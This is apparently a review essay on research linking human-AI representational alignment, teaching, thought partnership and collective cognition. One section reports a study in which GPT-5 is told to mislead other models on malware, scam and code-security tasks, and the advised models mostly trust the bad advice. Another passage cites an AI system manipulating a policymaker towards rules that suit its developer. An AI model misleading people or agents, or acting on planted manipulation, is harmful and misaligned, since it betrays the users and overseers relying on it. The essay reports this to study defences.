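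Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring what people want, is prone to this mistake. It works backwards from a person's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, usually assuming that the person understands the situation. Let ζ be the path someone takes and R the rewards. The usual method estimates P(R | ζ). Rane and colleagues added T̃, the person's own simplified picture of how the world works, and estimated the two together:

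P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They tested both methods on simulated walkers in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had notches that a walker could pass through, but not every walker noticed them. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and so could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The usual method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

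One hundred people watched the same paths, and 70% inferred the right preference in the hard case, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the usual one, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's picture of the world when prompted, but not that they do so unprompted.

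In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Bruna, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue generally that concepts have to come before values. The maze study supports a slightly different claim, because the successful observer knows about the notches and so doesn't share the walker's concepts. It succeeds by keeping an accurate map and a separate model of the walker's mistaken one, an ability that triplet agreement wouldn't detect.

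Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the link with representations more directly. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. A simple learning agent then repeatedly chose from a list of ten actions and received roughly the human rating as its reward. The agent's representation was a fixed table of similarities taken from one of 20 language models. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

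On the new actions, agents with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer choices rated below 50 (−0.69). Eight of the other nine qualities showed the same pattern. The exception was difficulty, which probably varies from person to person. As a check, the researchers gave one agent the human similarity judgments and another a table based only on the length of each description. The first made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000, and the second made 438.

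During learning, more aligned agents earned higher rewards for morality but made slightly more choices rated below 50. These choices were mostly just under the cutoff, and these agents took far fewer of the really bad actions. When the researchers had nine chat models do the task directly, the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.10. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so there was little room for improvement.

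The researchers set the agent's goal by rewarding it for doing what people approve of, so none of this means that it shared people's values. If they had reversed the ratings, the agent's predictions would have reversed too, and the same human-like similarities would have helped it find the worst actions just as efficiently.

Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment, which fits their evidence. Sucholutsky and Griffiths claim that it is a prerequisite, but that evidence doesn't support this claim, since a correlation can't show that something is necessary. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the wider literature, similarly concludes that no single mechanism is likely to solve value alignment.

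### Teaching

The game with Alice and Bob is also a model of teaching, and Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues turned it into an experiment in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2024). A teacher and a student each see the same items on a grid, where neighbouring items usually belong to the same category. The teacher reveals one labelled example from each category, and the student guesses the rest. The researchers can reduce the alignment between teacher and student by swapping items on the teacher's grid, and reduce the teacher's expertise by giving the teacher some wrong labels.

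Machine teachers taught 480 people, using either blank cells or the stick-figure dinosaurs from the earlier less-than-one-shot study. Students generally did better with better-aligned teachers, though the pattern was less clear when each column of the grid was a category. An error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 was about as useful as one with an alignment of 0.8 that got 40% of the labels wrong.

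This comparison is weaker than it sounds because all the teachers in the human experiment were error-free. The researchers simulated mistakes afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and regrading the students' work, so no participant saw a wrong label or had a reason to stop trusting a teacher.

The researchers then used simulated students to study whole classes. A teacher who adapted to the students did very well with one student, but the average result fell quickly as the class grew and the students' representations became more varied. This led to GRADE-Match, a procedure that assigns each student to a teacher based on both alignment and accuracy.

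In simulations with 1,000 students and 30 teachers, GRADE-Match did little better than the simpler policy of sending everyone to the most accurate teacher. When students came in clusters with similar representations, they scored an average of 38% with GRADE-Match and 37% with the simpler policy, compared with 33% under random assignment and 43% under the best possible assignment. Without clusters, both policies averaged 39%, but with GRADE-Match the top tenth of students scored higher (61% against 57%) and the bottom tenth slightly lower (24% against 25%). GRADE-Match would also be much harder to use in a real school, because the school would have to measure how every student and teacher represents the subject.

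## AI systems as partners in thought

Unlike the teacher in the teaching experiments, people who think together usually don't already have the answers, and each has to keep track of what the other wants, knows and has misunderstood. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024, Collins and colleagues proposed AI systems that could keep track of these things too.

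### Partners and tools

A tool, in their sense, serves its user without any model of what the user believes, as even a very good spellchecker does. Partners have beliefs about each other and about the world, and they produce joint work. For example, a colleague who reads a draft, works out what the writer was trying to argue and objects to it is a partner.

Collins and colleagues set three requirements. The system should understand the person, including their goals, mistaken beliefs and limited time. The person should be able to understand the system. Both should understand the world, since two partners who understood only each other could agree on something false.

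Their proposed design is Bayesian. The system has explicit models of the task, the world and the person, and it uses them to work backwards from what the person does and says:

P(goal, beliefs | actions, words) ∝ P(actions, words | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

The first term on the right is the model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with that goal and those beliefs would act and speak this way. The maze study of concept alignment used much the same inference, but a thought partner also has to decide how to help.

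One of their example domains is household assistance. Suppose a person takes three plates from a cupboard and asks an assistant to get the forks, without saying how many. The table could be for two, three or four people, and the assistant starts by treating these as equally likely. Someone laying a table for two would rarely take three plates (say 5% of the time), someone laying it for three usually would (90%), and someone laying it for four might take three first (30%). Rescaling these figures to add up to 100% gives probabilities of 4% for two people, 72% for three and 24% for four. There is therefore a 76% chance that a fourth fork is unnecessary, and the assistant should bring it only if a second trip would be more than about three times as annoying as a spare fork.

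These numbers are invented, but a system called CLIPS makes this kind of inference in simulated homes and puzzle mazes. It uses a language model for one step, estimating how likely a person with a given plan would be to use those words. Another example, WatChat, helps programmers who are puzzled by a result by working out which mistaken belief about the programming language would explain their surprise, then correcting it.

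### The case for trained models

Collins and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2024 met their requirements only some of the time. They doubted that language models had reliable models of people or the world, and offered their design as an alternative to simply training larger language models.

The rival view is that a large enough model will learn to represent people's goals and beliefs anyway, because doing so helps it predict what they write. Not having to list the possible goals in advance is a serious advantage, since the fork assistant can only consider the goals its designers gave it, and most conversations have no such list.

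Developments since 2024 have mostly favoured the rival view. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (2025), Oktar, Collins and colleagues, with Sucholutsky as last author, wrote that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 let people learn, create and plan with AI far beyond what other AI tools allowed. These models got their abilities from training rather than from a hand-built Bayesian model of the user.

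The doubts about reliability have held up better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The models did best with a moderate amount of deliberation and tended to fail when they deliberated for long. Hand-built structure may therefore still be useful for checking a trained model, and Sucholutsky's group has tried using it that way.

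### When reasoning in words makes answers worse

To follow a system's thinking, a person needs it in words. Language models can provide this through chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. It usually helps with mathematics and logic. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where it does harm. They took six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were:

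| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise strings that follow a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face from five similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that include exceptions to a rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (one of three datasets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four flats (easiest version) | 80% | 87% |

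The third task shows how the harm can arise. The model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds, with feedback. One feature predicted the right group 80% of the time, while the number plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o reasoned in words, it relied on the general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten. When it answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third round. A strong instruction to match number plates removed the difference, so the model could do the task but used a poor strategy by default.

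The paper's table is more informative than its headline figure, a drop of 36.3 percentage points on the grammar task. That figure compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, a different model whose built-in reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. The effect also varied between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse on the grammar task when it reasoned.

All the models date from 2024, but later work has found similar problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking improved performance on questions about social intentions but worsened it on some questions about everyday physics. Neither result shows how current models would do on the original six tasks.

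### Trusting bad advice

An AI partner that works on someone's behalf will also meet people and programs trying to mislead it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well language models resist such attempts. The October revision of the paper used six recent models. The 24 tasks involved finding a safe download among real malware sites, choosing the best deal among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave advice at every step. The researchers told it either to help or to mislead.

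Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice cut it to about 31%. Yet when asked to rate the proposed actions on a scale from −1 to 1, the models gave the helpful adviser's actions an average of 0.54 and the malicious adviser's −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust advice too readily, not because they can't evaluate it.

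Their remedy is a small Bayesian program around the model. In separate conversations, the model identifies the action the adviser wants, rates it (v) and says what it would do without advice. The program keeps a trust score, λ, which starts at 0.5. When the adviser and the model disagree, it follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of the model's own success rate. With the paper's settings, the first rating changes the score to:

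λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

The researchers compared this program with a simple warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. Their averages imply these success rates:

| Protection | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 67% | 74% |

The program protects well against bad advice, but largely by ignoring advice of any kind. For a model with a success rate of 0.7, the first piece of advice needs a rating above 0.89 to prevail, and a typical good one, rated 0.54, raises λ only to 0.57. Most of the tasks involve a single decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust. The program keeps less than 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, although Robinson and colleagues say that it largely keeps the benefits. They attribute the loss mainly to the models' high success rates without help.

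If all failures are equally bad, the program is worth using only when more than about 32% of advisers are malicious. Above about 39%, ignoring all advisers would be better still. The case for the program is stronger when a mistake could wipe a computer.

### The speedup illusion

People misjudge AI systems too. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how much time people expect AI to save. The study had 1,237 participants and used 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.

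On average, people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, compared with 17 seconds for help from a highly intelligent person. They accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted, so the real saving was less than ten seconds and not statistically significant. On the harder tasks, AI saved about 26 seconds. On one logic problem, people expected to save more than two minutes but instead took almost two minutes longer, mostly because the model's answers were long and hard to understand.

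The work did feel easier with AI, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, which is plausible but untested. They also worry that the illusion could lead to more AI use, which would then strengthen the illusion, but the study did not follow anyone over time.

The participants with AI had to use it, though few people would normally open a chatbot to name one Olympic medallist. The researchers also excluded wrong and low-effort answers, which were slightly more common among people working alone (6.3% against 4.0%), so the comparison leaves out any benefit from AI in getting more answers right. It is good evidence of poor calibration on short tasks but provides little evidence about jobs that take hours.

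### Groups of people and machines

Even if AI helps each person who uses it, the population as a whole may not end up knowing more, because of a paradox Alan Rogers described in 1988, now called Rogers' paradox. In a changing world, people can learn what works by trial and error, which takes effort and sometimes fails, or they can copy someone else with less effort. Copying works better than experimenting while most people experiment, because there is plenty of up-to-date knowledge to copy. As copying spreads, more people copy outdated behaviour, until copying does no better than experimenting. Since experimenters do only as well as they did before anyone copied, the population is no better off than it was without copying.

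*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a simulation of this kind with 1,000 agents. Agents could consult the AI without penalty, and its knowledge matched the population's average. Collective understanding settled at 0.58, the same as without the AI. This result depends on the simulations, because the paper's equations don't produce the balance it describes. Under those equations, with the paper's numbers, copying would always do worse than experimenting.

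Collective understanding did rise when people checked the AI's answer and worked the problem out themselves if it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p and a person working alone with probability q, the chance of success becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.58 and q = 0.627, the formula gives 0.84, but it assumes that people can always recognise a wrong answer, which is often the hardest part.

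The researchers also simulated loss of skill by making each use of the AI reduce a person's own learning ability by 10%, so that ten uses left 35% of it. They assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it. This loss of skill cancelled some of the benefit of checking. When people could also learn from each other, they gradually abandoned the AI and collective understanding stayed high. The paradox also depends on the AI having only the knowledge that people already have. In the simulations, an AI that could easily and reliably make its own discoveries raised everyone's understanding.

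Experiments with real people have had more mixed results. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and an AI system writes the code. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in code. At each of 15 steps, an instructor compared the picture with the best version so far and asked for changes, which GPT-5 then coded. A selector then decided whether to keep the new version.

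With people as instructors and selectors, the drawings became about 23% more like the originals, according to independent human raters. With GPT-5 in both roles, the drawings got worse. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words, against 18 for people, but limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. GPT-5 described the animal in detail, while people tended to say what needed fixing. In mixed chains, quality fell steadily as GPT-5 took more of the turns. Mixed groups did best when people gave the instructions and GPT-5 judged the results.

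*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared people, Gemini 2.5 Flash and mixed groups of the two in a word-guessing game. Players looked for a hidden word, guided by scores for how close in meaning each guess was, and passed their best guess to the next player. Mixed groups averaged 87.8 points, compared with 65.3 for AI alone, and also beat groups of people, though the people had caught up by the last rounds. Gemini nearly always searched close to the guess it received, whereas people were more willing to try something unrelated when the score was low.

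The two experiments plausibly had different results because a wild guess in the word game does little harm, while a poor instruction in the drawing task can spoil work that later players have to build on. Only the best guess is passed on in the word game, and Gemini's narrow search is useful there once someone has found the right area. Both AI-only groups also consisted of copies of one model, which are likely to have the same weaknesses. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the word-game score to 72.8, still well below that of the human-AI groups.

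### Risks and remedies

Oktar and colleagues sort the risks of thought partners by scale, and separate faults in the system from problems in how people use it. Their examples come from medicine and government:

| Scale | Fault in the system | Problem in use |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Generic advice, such as suggesting diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Unclear responsibility for a misdiagnosis |
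| One person over time | Manipulation, such as steering a policymaker towards rules that suit the developer | Loss of skill in a doctor who always consults the system |
| Society | Fragility, if central banks depend on a system that fails | Officials who use the same model overlook local needs |

For single conversations, the paper proposes AI systems that stop or hand over to a person when they are likely to fail, and detailed logs of who contributed what. For individuals, it recommends regular thinking without AI, and tests of people's abilities with and without it. For society, it calls for competition between developers and more places where people think together. It acknowledges that logs threaten privacy and that policing sameness of thought could become a way of controlling thought. The paper is a commentary and doesn't test any of these measures.

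An earlier experiment tested one remedy, friction, or making an AI system slightly harder to consult. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed a language model's answer. In the friction group, anyone who had beaten the model in a short quiz on a subject had to click a second button, shown with a reminder of both scores.

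The friction group consulted the model less in every subject, with no significant difference in accuracy. In foreign policy, for example, they got 46% right, compared with 40% in the other group. The researchers see friction as a way to reduce overreliance, but consulting the model less doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since some participants had consulted it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

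The friction group also consulted the model less in biology, where nobody saw the second button. The model was right about 90% of the time in biology, while both groups scored 67%, so they would have done much better by copying its answers. Both groups relied on the model too little, and friction in other subjects made the friction group rely on it even less.

### The current programme

Sucholutsky's lab has organised its safety work around diagnosing failures, understanding when people defer to AI and building interventions. *Safe and trustworthy thought partners* gives the friction study as an example of an intervention. The lab is also trying to build partners for particular kinds of work. According to *Applied thought partnership*, examples include partners for tutoring and research in graduate-level mathematics, and music-editing tools that the lab is developing with collaborators at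 NYU and Cornell. The lab chooses applications that can also contribute to the basic science.

His autumn 2026 graduate seminar combines the three lines of work. According to Purdue University, students read research in machine learning, cognitive science and human-computer interaction on how to measure what human and AI minds have in common, how to design systems that use it, and how partnerships fail. The failures on the syllabus are overreliance, persuasion, de-skilling and collective dysfunction. The group's own evidence seems weakest on de-skilling, where its main result is the simulation that assumed a 10% loss.
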